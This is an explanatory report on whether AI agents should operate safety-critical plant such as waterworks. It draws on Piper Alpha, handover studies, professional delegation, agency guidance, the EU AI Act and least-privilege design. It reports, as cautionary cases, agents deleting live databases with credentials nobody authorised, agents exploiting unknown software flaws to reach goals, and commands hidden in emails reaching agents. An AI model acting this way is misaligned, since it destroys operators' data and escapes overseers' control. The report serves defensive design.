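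At the waterworks, engineers could reduce this conflict by letting maintenance reports block a pump but never release it. To release the pump, a staff member would have to go and look at it. A false report could still keep the pump off, which is a hazard when pressure is low, but it couldn't start a pump that someone is working on.

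## What can be learned from people who act on delegated authority?

The rule that a pump stays off until somebody has gone to look at it is much older than AI. People have always had to act for others with incomplete information, and some occupations have developed institutions to deal with this, often after accidents. A contractor or an incoming shift works on equipment that somebody else has changed. Trainee doctors may not know the limits of their own competence, a ship's pilot knows the harbour but not the ship, and an agent in law makes commitments for a principal whose wishes they only partly know.

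### Piper Alpha and the permit to work

Maintenance crews and contractors in hazardous plants work under a permit to work. *Why are permit to work systems important?*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a formal system that states exactly what work a crew will do, when, and which parts of the plant are safe. The crew signs the permit to show that it understands the risks. HSE regards permits as a way for managers, operators and the people doing the work to communicate.

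That communication failed on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Two pumps, A and B, injected condensate, a liquid consisting mostly of propane, into the pipeline that carried oil ashore. On 6 July 1988, pump A was out of service for two jobs, each with its own permit. One was a pump overhaul, which had not begun. The other was work on the pump's relief valve, which lets fluid escape if the pressure gets too high. The day shift had removed the valve and closed the open pipe with a metal cover. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), no lifting equipment was available when the valve was ready to go back, so the fitter suspended the valve permit until the next day.

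At about 21:45, pump B stopped and the operators couldn't restart it. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that they had most likely turned to pump A. As little as 30 kilograms of condensate leaked from the loose cover, and the first explosion followed at about 22:00. Fire then ruptured the gas pipelines from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers. The inquiry couldn't be certain of the cause, because most of the physical evidence had sunk and none of the platform's senior managers had survived.

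According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018), the operators knew that pump A was out of service, that work on it had not started and that its fault was not especially serious. They did not know that the relief valve was missing. Macleod and Richardson think it was not unreasonable, given this information, to consider restarting the pump. The case therefore closely fits the definition of incomplete-context harm, although people rather than software made the decision.

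They did not know the valve was missing, for fairly ordinary reasons. It belonged one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away, so its absence was hard to see from the pump. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, filed by trade and not by location. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) adds that the two permits did not refer to each other, and that the staff who handed over to the night shift discussed the pump but not the valve.

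The written procedure should have closed some of these gaps. It required maintenance and operating staff to inspect the site and sign off permits together. But the operators were busy with their own handover at that time of day, and maintenance staff had got used to signing the permits and leaving them in an office. The inquiry found that the procedure was inadequate, staff did not comply with it, they lacked adequate training, and nobody monitored it.

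Managers had assumed the system worked because they heard no bad news. A rigger had died on the platform less than a year earlier, in an accident that exposed the same weaknesses. The operating company, Occidental, made no substantial improvements even after a court fined it. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen had found senior management "too easily satisfied" about safety (Hansard, 1990).

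Managers on the platforms neighbouring Piper Alpha knew that something was wrong there but not how bad it was, and they assumed that somebody would tell them if they needed to shut down. But the explosion had cut off communications. One platform began to stop its oil production about 40 minutes after the explosion and another after about an hour, and in the meantime their oil fed the fire beneath the gas pipelines. An AI agent instructed to keep pumping until told otherwise could make the same mistake.

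An AI agent with access to the permits could have read them all in seconds, including the valve's, but a search for only "pump A" might have missed the valve too, because it had its own number, PSV-504. That search would be reliable only if the database recorded that PSV-504 protects pump A. HSE recommends linking related permits, which a crew can do on paper with a cross-reference. For an agent, the equivalent would be a record of which devices each machine depends on, and a rule that prevents the machine from being started while any of those devices has an open permit.

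The agent would still depend on what crews write down. On Piper Alpha, permits often lacked signatures or gas test results. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists wrong information on the permit among the ways such systems fail. Loss Prevention Bulletin reported 30 years after the disaster that missing signatures were still a common fault. An agent could at least treat a job with a missing signature as unfinished. Permits also can't replace physical barriers. Nobody had locked pump A's isolation valves closed, so the operators could open them from a panel beside the pump.

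### What a handover note leaves out

HSE's *Shift handover* divides a handover into three parts. Outgoing staff prepare, the two shifts exchange information, and incoming staff cross-check it as they take over. HSE recommends talking face to face as well as leaving written notes. Many accidents have followed from poor handovers, and most of these involved planned maintenance.

In *Passing the Baton*, Parke, Hobbs and Kanki tested how much talking adds to notes when one person hands a job over to another. In their laboratory experiment, 50 people took turns replacing corroded nuts and washers on a set of eight bolts. Each person worked for ten minutes, then had five minutes to hand over the unfinished job. The table shows how many bolts had errors at the end.

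| What the next person received | Bolts with errors, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Written notes only | 6.2 |
| No message, only the parts as the last person had left them | 4.8 |
| Notes and an audio recording | 4.0 |
| Notes and a video recording | 3.6 |
| Notes and a face-to-face conversation | 3.5 |

People who could leave only notes wrote much longer ones, but this did not make up for the lack of a conversation. Notes alone had a worse average result than no message at all, though that difference could be due to chance. Being able to ask questions doesn't seem to explain the benefit of talking, since recordings helped almost as much. Parke and colleagues suggest that the benefit came from non-verbal cues. A speaker's tone, for example, can reveal which part of the job is doubtful.

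AI agents usually hand over work as text, the method that did worst in this experiment. Agents might not do as badly, because a language model can take in a long note much faster than a person with ten minutes to work. But a note from one agent to another can also leave out the first agent's doubts. Engineers could require the outgoing agent to list what it has not confirmed, such as "valve reported closed, position not checked". The incoming agent could then check those points against the plant before sending any command, which corresponds to the third part of HSE's handover.

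### The trainee doctor

Hospital trainees learn by treating patients, so hospitals can't wait until trainees know everything before letting them start. Instead, hospitals widen a trainee's privileges step by step. *Would I Trust or Will I Trust?* (ten Cate and Jarrett, 2023) describes "entrustable professional activities", units of work that trainees may do with less and less supervision once they have shown mastery. Unsupervised practice generally also requires a licence.

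A supervisor's trust in a trainee applies to a particular task and patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a student taking a medical history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might be content to hear the student's summary, but might want to be in the room if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, on the training of medical physicists, counts knowing when to seek help as part of being trustworthy. A trainee with gaps in their knowledge can work fairly safely if they notice the gaps and ask for help.

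*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* extends this approach to AI systems and warns that a model may pass examinations but fail when faced with local protocols or incomplete information. At a waterworks, staff could let an agent start pumps unsupervised on ordinary days but not during maintenance. This permission is narrower than letting the agent act on all its recommendations.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose something similar for networks of AI agents. Under their "graduated authority", agents that are trusted little have strict limits and mandatory oversight, while those with good reputations work with minimal intervention. The researchers point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

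A record can also mislead without any such selection. Suppose an agent starts a standby pump 500 times under supervision with no accident, and the pump is open for repair on one occasion in 1,000. The chance that the pump was never open during those 500 starts is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent. The agent may therefore earn wider privileges without ever having faced an open pump. Hospitals use simulators to prepare trainees for rare emergencies, and engineers could similarly test an agent in simulations where the pump is open for repair.

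Hospitals don't always follow their own model. Supervisors often make these decisions implicitly and under workload pressure. *Beyond the Numbers* lists a supervisor's general readiness to trust people as one influence on the decisions. A short-staffed control room would have a similar incentive to let an agent act alone before it was ready.

Two differences make this approach to entrustment harder to apply to AI. First, a doctor remains the same person after a promotion, but a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight, and the new one may be worse in some respects. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, guessed more often than its predecessor. After a replacement, the plant would have to repeat at least some of the supervised period. Second, letting an AI agent practise on a live plant brings less benefit to justify the risk. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*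 notes that too little autonomy holds back a trainee's learning, but an AI agent typically doesn't learn from its own shifts unless somebody retrains it or saves what it found.

### The ship's pilot

Harbour pilots board ships they may never have seen. They know the channel, the currents and the local traffic, while the ship's master knows how the vessel turns and stops and whether anything on board is broken. The pilot normally directs the ship's movements, but the master stays in command and can overrule the pilot. Before they set off, the crew gives the pilot a card with the ship's dimensions and handling characteristics, and the pilot explains the planned route.

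An invented case shows why they need each other's information. A channel is 13 metres deep, which the pilot knows, and the ship reaches 11.5 metres below the surface, which the master knows. That leaves 1.5 metres of clearance when the ship is at rest. But a moving ship sits lower in the water, an effect called squat. A common rule of thumb for narrow channels is

s = C × V² / 50

where s is the squat in metres, V is the speed in knots and C measures how fully the hull fills a box of the same length, width and depth. For a bulky ship with C = 0.8, the squat at 10 knots is 1.6 metres, so the ship hits the bottom. At 6 knots it is about 0.6 metres, and the ship passes with about 0.9 metres to spare. Neither the pilot nor the master could have worked out a safe speed alone.

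A general-purpose AI agent in a plant is in a similar position, because it may have a lot of information about pumps and valves in general but little about the ones in that plant. The equivalent of the pilot's card would list facts such as how fast each valve closes, which pumps must not run together and what is open for repair today. If the card had a standard format, a missing entry would also be easy to see. With such a card, the agent that shut the valve on the firefighters' water main would at least have been told how slowly to close it.

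The pilot's half of the exchange is just as useful. Staff often can't tell which facts an agent lacks until they see its plan. If the agent states before the shift that it will start the standby pump when the pressure falls, somebody may remember the open pump. But a pilot's job usually lasts only a few hours, while an agent may run for months, so the plant would have to repeat the exchange at every shift and after every repair.

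### The agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, agents must stay within the authority the principal has given them and pass on facts that matter to the principal's decisions. Suppose a company sends a buyer to an auction with authority to pay up to £50,000 for a machine, and the buyer finds a crack in its frame. A bid of £40,000 would be within the limit, but the buyer should report the crack before bidding.

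Authority in this sense is narrower than technical permission, which determines only what a system can do. The token in the PocketOS case let the agent delete the company's database, but nobody had authorised the deletion. An AI agent under a comparable duty to inform would also report weaknesses in the information it was acting on. It might tell the control room that it was about to start the standby pump and had only the controller's report that the pump was available.

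These rules don't apply directly to AI agents, since the law generally treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. Economists have a broader theory of principals and agents, which covers cases where the two have different information and possibly different interests. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems and proposes a mandate that records an agent's purpose, scope, authority and duration, and whether the agent may delegate. An agent that passes on part of its task can't give another agent more authority than it has itself.

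A mandate of this kind would have helped in the PocketOS case but not in the pump example, where the agent had the authority to start the pump. The theory usually deals with an agent who knows more than the principal and may exploit that advantage. In the pump example, the principal's own staff had the decisive fact, and the agent had no interests of its own to pursue. The principal would therefore need a duty to inform the agent, as well as the reverse. American law already requires principals to warn their agents of hidden dangers in the work. That rule is meant to protect the agent from harm, but a plant could adopt a wider version in which nobody may open a machine without first telling every person and system that can start it.

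### Reluctance to question an instruction

All these institutions assume that the subordinate will speak up. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a gap in rank, experience or ability that hinders communication. Junior staff may not voice a concern because the gap is too wide. Senior staff may also overestimate what a junior knows and leave too much out of their instructions, as the operators at the waterworks did with "Keep the pressure up".

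Training can give AI agents a compliance bias, which may make them similarly reluctant. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a person carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that for current AI systems, this zone covers every request that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction.

The problem can grow when agents pass tasks along a chain. At the waterworks, one agent might ask a second to restore the pressure, and the second might tell a third to start the standby pump. Neither message looks dangerous, so no agent has an obvious reason to stop. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a technically safe request is too ambiguous in context, and then to challenge it or ask a person to verify it. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept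 full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. An AI agent cannot pay for a wrecked pump, so the first option would work only if a company or an insurer backed the agent.

The framework calls for steeper authority gradients for actions that can't be undone. That makes sense if it means tighter control over what an agent may do, but the researchers also say that steep gradients discourage objections. A plant would need to strictly limit an agent's authority to start a pump, for example, while leaving it free to question the order to start it.

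Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but report no experiments with it. Getting agents to object at the right moments may be difficult. In tests by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, an instruction to pause also stopped GPT-4o on almost every safe task.

### Where the analogies break down

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work for AI agents. Liability is the most obvious difference. A doctor can lose a licence and a negligent contractor can go to prison, but when an AI agent causes harm, only the people and companies around it can bear the consequences. Piper Alpha suggests that holding a company liable isn't enough by itself, since Occidental did not repair the permit system after being fined. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against "moral crumple zones", in which a company adds a person to the chain of decisions mainly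 to take the blame, without giving that person real control.

People have a reason to look before they start a machine, because it could injure them. They can also hear a strange noise or smell gas where no one has installed a sensor. These safeguards are valuable but unreliable. Nobody at pump A could see the missing valve, and fear of one danger can distract people from another. Piper Alpha's crew routinely switched the fire pumps to manual because the intakes could suck in divers, and when the fire came nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Macleod and Richardson explain that it is easier to imagine a colleague being drawn into a pipe than a highly unlikely fire.

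An operator with ten years at a plant remembers the day two pumps shook the pipework, but an AI agent may lose such a lesson when its session ends. Tomašev and colleagues describe long-term memory as an open research problem and say that current models don't readily support continual learning. Agents can save notes for later sessions, but this only helps if the notes include the lesson and the agent finds it later. If agents take over most routine work, staff may also lose the experience they need to fill gaps in the agents' knowledge.

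Handovers between people work partly because the incoming shift looks at the job afresh. When both shifts are copies of one model, the second may accept the same doubtful interpretation as the first. An AI agent's speed also removes a chance to catch errors. On Piper Alpha, about 15 minutes passed between the failure of pump B and the explosion, during which somebody who knew about the valve might have mentioned it. An AI agent could have sent the start command within seconds of the failure.

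Supervisors can also ask people what they were unsure of. The answer may be incomplete or self-serving, but a colleague who has worked with someone for years learns how to interpret it. An AI agent will readily answer too, but in the software experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, the models' confidence hardly distinguished success from failure.

### Where AI has the advantage

Some of the weaknesses that led to Piper Alpha are easier to avoid with software. An agent can check the permits before every start, as carefully at the end of a night shift as at the beginning, without having to walk to another office or skip a check because the handover is busy. But Reid and colleagues note that language models tend to lose track of a task over long contexts, so a separate query for each machine may be safer than giving the agent the whole archive at once.

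Investigators could also rerun an AI agent's decision with the valve's permit included, if the plant had saved the agent's inputs and the exact version of the model. Cullen's inquiry had to piece together the operators' decision from the accounts of survivors and other witnesses.

Lessons can also spread faster among AI agents than among human crews. Loss Prevention Bulletin reported in 2018 that crews still occasionally removed pumps or other equipment without covering the open pipes, three decades after Piper Alpha. A company that runs the same agent at 50 plants could add a check for open permits to all of them in a day. It would have to test the change at one plant first, because a faulty check would spread just as fast. The check would cover only what the permits record, so somebody would still have to climb to the floor above the pump to see whether the valve was there.

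## Should AI systems control safety-critical equipment at all?

A plant can widen an AI agent's privileges gradually, as hospitals do with trainees, but people disagree about how far those privileges should go. National cybersecurity agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions. Some software engineers want agents to handle every fault first and call a person only when they get stuck. A few companies already let AI control physical equipment within fixed limits.

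### The case for restriction

Cybersecurity agencies have recommended limits on AI in two joint documents. In December 2025, CISA and its partners wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning decisions about physical safety, such as protecting people from a dam or a chemical process. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners advised organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems.

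| Country | Signed the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT | Signed the May 2026 guidance on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, the FBI | CISA, the National Security Agency |
| Australia | ASD's ACSC | ASD's ACSC |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre | National Cyber Security Centre |
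| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security | – |
| Netherlands | National Cyber Security Centre | – |

Both documents are voluntary. The December guidance has a disclaimer saying so, and the May guidance only makes recommendations. The May guidance also deals mainly with ordinary IT and refers readers to the December guidance for operational technology.

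Newer American guidance may use different terms, because federal agencies have called AI in general "super intelligence" since September 2026. For example, *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT*, from the security company Nozomi Networks, refers to ten "key practices" from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA.

The agencies' main argument is about reliability. A language model can fabricate a plausible reading or explanation, and operators who believe it may create unsafe conditions or damage equipment. Engineers also struggle to work out why a model made a decision, which makes errors hard to diagnose and safety certification hard to obtain. CISA and its partners describe tools that explain a model's reasoning, but say it is unclear whether these are good enough for OT. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same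 readings can produce different answers.

The agencies also doubt that plants always need AI, and they advise owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing something newer and more complex. Their worked example is a modest use of AI, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The main risk they list is that a wrong prediction would lead the plant to replace equipment too early.

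ASD's ACSC and its partners present their restriction as provisional. Until standards and test methods mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility over efficiency. They also recommend giving agents more autonomy in stages and withdrawing it after failures.

This view is hard to apply because staff can't always tell which decisions affect safety. On most mornings, starting the standby pump at the waterworks is a routine task that staff could reasonably class as low-risk. The maintenance crew's work made it a safety decision, and the agent didn't know about the crew. Staff could instead class each command by the worst harm it could cause. That would restrict the pump command, but also almost every other command that moves machinery, which would come close to banning AI control.

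### The case for letting agents respond first

The most forceful case for the permissive view comes from software operations. Software companies usually keep an engineer on call to respond to automatic alerts. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that they do this only because investigating a fault used to require a person. Teams set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking anyone, so they ignore weak signals such as a slight rise in response times. An AI agent could investigate all of these signals, and a team could run thousands of checks instead of fifty.

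In Tane's scheme, an agent examines each alert and closes false alarms with an explanation. For a real fault, it tests several explanations in parallel and repairs what it can. It calls an engineer only when the problem is new, and hands over the evidence it has collected. Tane adds that agents now write most code, so production systems change faster than people can work out what broke.

Tane's proposal is more cautious than its title. Many repairs would be pull requests, which are proposed code changes that an engineer accepts or rejects. He suggests that teams start with a single noisy alert and give the agent read-only access to data. For two weeks, they would count how often an engineer reached a conclusion that the agent had missed. He reports no results from such a trial, and he is building a product based on the idea.

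Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, in a similar way for faults in the system that builds and tests its software. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a message about roughly 44 tests that weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody turned on a feature flag, a switch for part of the software, earlier that day. This is a vendor's account of a success, in a setting where a wrong answer would typically waste some engineering time.

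Tane writes that his approach works only if the agent can see everything a senior engineer would look at, including logs, recent changes, the code and the links between them. Plants rarely meet this condition. Most of that information already exists as data in a software company, but at the waterworks the decisive fact was on a clipboard.

### Hochstein's reply

Hochstein (2026), who writes about failures in complex software, answered Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He points out that operations work consists of control actions that keep a system healthy, so putting agents on call adds control automation. He considers AI agents the most complex software people have ever built.

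Hochstein sees the complexity of AI agents as both useful and dangerous. Under Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, a controller must be more complex to handle more situations. An agent's complexity lets it deal with many kinds of fault, but also makes its behaviour hard to predict. Hochstein cites security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which he says agents pursued their goals in ways no human colleague would, including by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. These incidents show how far an agent's methods can depart from what staff expect, although the agents didn't necessarily lack context.

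Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents. He worries about an incident that an agent can't fix but makes worse by trying, before any engineer gets involved. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, possibly while it was still making changes. Hochstein mentions the 737 MAX, whose pilots were in a similar position when MCAS kept pushing the nose down after they had corrected it.

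This is a prediction, but other evidence supports its central point. Tane's rule relies on the agent to recognise when a problem is beyond it, which agents did poorly in the software experiments by Kaddour and colleagues. The pump example is a harder case because nothing looked new, so an agent following the rule would have had no reason to call anyone.

Hochstein also thinks that more capable models will be harder to predict. The evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised targets better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test, but a model can stay within stated limits and still act in ways people don't expect.

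### People make mistakes too

Supporters of automation can object that AI should be compared with human operators, not with perfection. People probably started the wrong pump on Piper Alpha, and human errors also cause many telecom outages. If an AI system made fewer mistakes than the staff, keeping it out would make operations less safe. That harm is easy to overlook, because nobody investigates the accidents that a rejected system would have prevented.

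Suppose, as an invented example, that pressure falls dangerously 200 times a year across a group of waterworks. If operators respond wrongly or too late in 1 case out of 100, there are two accidents a year. An agent that errs in 1 case out of 400 would cause one accident every two years, so it would be safer unless its average accident did more than four times as much harm as an operator's. It could, because a slow operator leaves a district short of water for a few minutes, while an agent that starts an open pump can injure somebody. Nobody has published comparable error rates for agents and operators in real plants.

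The alternative to an AI agent is often ordinary automation rather than a person. A relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure without a model or an operator, and it acts faster than either. Refusing to use AI therefore makes operations less safe only where it would do better than both staff and fixed rules. In the simulated sewer system in eastern China, the agents prevented most of the flooding and overflow that occurred under the existing rules. If the results were similar in real sewers, keeping the agents out would mean more sewage in streets and rivers.

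The comparison also has to include automation's effect on staff. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run a plant by hand. If agents called people only for novel problems, operators would have to handle the hardest cases with little practice. Similarly, an autopilot can be safer than pilots on ordinary flights and still leave them less prepared to take over when it disconnects. Hochstein mentions Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft they rarely flew by hand at that altitude. All 228 people on board died.

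### Action within fixed limits

The middle view would let AI act alone, but only within limits that engineers have set beforehand. Aramco already does this at the Fadhili gas plant, where AI agents run with the existing control system's safety functions still in place. Google announced in 2018 that a machine-learning system was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Google's operators set the limits, the local control system checks each command against them, and staff can take over at any time.

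The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies allows some control by AI. It lists uses for machine learning in local controllers and asks owners to "limit", rather than ban, active control by AI without a person in the loop. The agencies also want plants to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI performs badly. They therefore disagree with the middle view mainly about language models and safety decisions, and much less about machine learning in routine control.

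Engineers can test fixed limits without understanding the model. If separate equipment keeps the pressure in a main between 3 and 5 bar, a strange decision by the agent can't burst the pipe through steady overpressure. But limits protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw. Starting the standby pump would have endangered the crew even though the pressure would have stayed well within that range. Safe limits can also change with the state of the plant, as when a repair leaves one section of pipe weaker than usual.

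Fadhili and Google's data centres provide better evidence for narrow controllers than for general-purpose agents, because each system has one job and a small set of possible actions. A language-model agent that can operate many kinds of equipment would need limits on combinations of actions, which are much harder to list. The companies involved also published the accounts of both systems themselves, so they may have left out failures. On present evidence, the case for letting AI act alone is strongest where its task is narrow, staff can reverse its actions, and a separate system protects people if the AI makes a mistake.

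### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban AI from controlling critical infrastructure. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure, and it sets conditions for them, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *Recital 55* of the Act explains that a failure of these components could endanger life and health on a large scale.

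These conditions don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, they start on 2 August 2028. Until the conditions take effect, the Act requires little of a waterworks that runs an AI agent, apart from measures to improve its staff's understanding of AI. General workplace safety rules still apply.

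Many existing systems will be exempt from the conditions even after December 2027. A system already in service by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, and the same exemption covers new units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It isn't clear whether replacing an agent's language model would count as a significant design change, although it could completely change the agent's behaviour.

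Much also depends on what counts as a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the test for infrastructure "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

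Under the July 2026 amendment, an AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance isn't a safety component. A system does count as one if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The supplier of the waterworks agent might present it as a tool for steady pressure and lower energy bills, but it would probably still be a safety component because it can start machinery and cut off a town's water.

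Even so, the test is about what happens when a system fails, and in the pump example nothing failed. A supplier could classify such an agent correctly and then look only for malfunctions. The Act's risk management rules also cover foreseeable risks in normal use, and a pump under repair is foreseeable.

### Rules for electricity and nuclear power

Older rules in electricity and nuclear power divide decisions between machines and people. When the frequency of a power grid falls too far, operators have only seconds to prevent a collapse, so EU law requires grid operators to have schemes that disconnect some customers automatically. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 hertz, disconnection starts at 49 hertz. These schemes follow fixed settings that engineers can calculate and test in advance.

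For decisions that need more judgement, the mandatory standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation require certified operators to staff the control-room positions that run the transmission grid in real time. Software can't hold that certificate. The standards don't prevent a certified operator from using an AI system's advice, so a control room could comply even if its operators accepted every recommendation.

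US nuclear rules make a similar division. A reactor must have a protection system that shuts it down automatically when it approaches its safety limits. But only licensed operators may manipulate the controls that affect its power, so an AI agent couldn't take over those controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been revising its regulations under a presidential order of May 2025, so the details may change.

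In the EU, the company that holds a reactor's licence has the main responsibility for nuclear safety and can't delegate it. If the company let an AI agent make a safety decision, it would still be responsible for the result.

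## What should an AI system be allowed to read, recommend and do?

A company responsible for an AI agent's actions can limit those actions in advance through privileges, the technical permissions to read data, change settings or operate equipment. The usual rule for granting privileges is least privilege, which gives a person or program only the permissions needed for the current task.

### Least privilege

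The classic statement of the rule is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which describes how to build computers that keep users out of each other's data. One of its eight design principles is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Teachers still use these principles. For example, Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page in *Principles*, a set of university lecture slides. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that limiting privileges mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors, so the rule applies to mistakes as well as attacks.

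A simple sum shows why it works. If an agent has several permissions, the damage to expect from it in a year is

D = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

where each p is the number of times a year the agent wrongly uses one permission and each d is the average damage when it does. Taking away a permission removes its term, whatever the value of p. Engineers therefore don't have to predict the mistake. Nobody at PocketOS foresaw the deletion, but a token that worked only for web domains would have prevented it.

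Most computer systems are far from this ideal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis which found that accounts on cloud platforms used only 1 percent of their permissions. The paper also describes a coding agent connected to GitHub, a site where developers store code. To summarise one project's open issues, the agent needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token lets it use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project its user can access.

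There can also be more than one "least" permission for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes pairs of permissions where each is just sufficient on its own and neither includes the other. At the waterworks, an agent might restore the pressure either by starting a pump or by opening a valve to the neighbouring zone. The rule doesn't determine which of the two could do more harm, so engineers have to decide.

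### Identity, expiry and checks

An agent can have its own permissions only if it has its own identity. If the waterworks agent logged in with an operator's password, it could do everything that operator may do, and investigators couldn't tell its commands from the operator's. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a register, and refusing access to any agent that isn't listed. CISA and its partners want logs to distinguish an AI system from ordinary users and machines. But Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that an identity alone doesn't establish authority.

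Permissions can expire with the task. If an agent needs to operate a valve for ten minutes a day, a permission that ends with the task cuts the time in which it could operate the valve by mistake by more than 99 percent, compared with a permanent permission. Without expiry, permissions accumulate even if every check is correct. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call and keeping to least privilege over time. But expiry can be dangerous in a plant. If the permission runs out while the agent is closing a valve in stages, the valve stays half closed and the agent can neither finish nor reverse the job. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether an operator or the ordinary controls would then take over.

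According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream agent systems grant authorisation once, at the start of a session, and give the agent every tool on the connected servers. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access and were sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering earlier results. If an agent receives permission at six in the morning to start a pump and staff withdraw it at noon, a system that relies on the earlier result would still let the agent start the pump that afternoon. Checking every call would prevent this, but the situation can also change between the check and the action, for example while a valve command waits a minute in a queue. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which deals with coding agents, recommends that checks cover that delay as well.

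Separate credentials for test and live systems help prevent the mix-ups that led to several of the database deletions. In the Prisma case, the reset would have been harmless if the agent's password had worked only on a disposable copy. The separation fails when the agent can reach the live credential, as it could at PocketOS. A separate service can reduce this risk by issuing a short-lived credential for each operation, so that no lasting password is left in files or logs.

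An agent that can edit its own permissions can get past any of these controls, so ASD's ACSC and its partners want plants to prohibit such self-editing. They also want plants to prohibit agents from passing authority to other agents without a record and an expiry time. The ban on self-editing doesn't cover indirect routes. The PocketOS agent used an existing permission that somebody had left accessible, without changing any. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" as everything it can cause to happen, including through any credential it can reach. By that definition, the agent's effective authority was much wider than the permissions PocketOS had meant to give it.

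### Commands, limits and roles

A list of allowed commands blocks everything that isn't on it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred such lists to lists of prohibitions because omissions are noticed sooner. If engineers forget to allow a legitimate command, the system refuses it and somebody soon complains, whereas a missing prohibition goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. Allow lists need maintenance too, and ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that outdated ones can give agents more access than anyone intended.

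A useful list of permitted commands has to cover the details of each command as well as its name, because a command that sounds safe can still do damage. In the Prisma case, a command to compare two database structures emptied the live database because of the address the agent supplied with it. A list for pumps could, for example, permit the start command only at certain stations.

Limits on range and rate of change apply to the numbers in a command. A maximum dose would have blocked the extreme lye setting at Oldsmar, regardless of who or what entered it. A rate limit would have helped the agent that raised the chlorine dose by 20 percent every five minutes. If the system had accepted only one increase every 25 minutes, the gauge would have registered the first increase before the agent could make the second. Such limits can also block a fast response when one is necessary, and they don't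 determine whether an action should happen at all. A minimum closing time for the valve on the firefighters' main would have protected the pipe from the pressure wave, but the firefighters would still have lost their water.

Plants can also divide the work between agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the waterworks, a reader could read emails, work orders and weather warnings but not operate any equipment. It would send a short, structured request to an actuator, which could operate pumps but would never see the emails, so a command hidden in an email couldn't reach it directly. This works only if the software can give the two agents different authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) finds that coding agents often can't do this because they apply a single policy to the whole task.

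Dividing the roles between agents creates another handover, and the agent that reads may leave out the line about the permit. The agent that acts then has less context than a single agent would have had. Engineers could reduce the risk by adding a mandatory field for open permits to the request, with "not checked" as an allowed entry.

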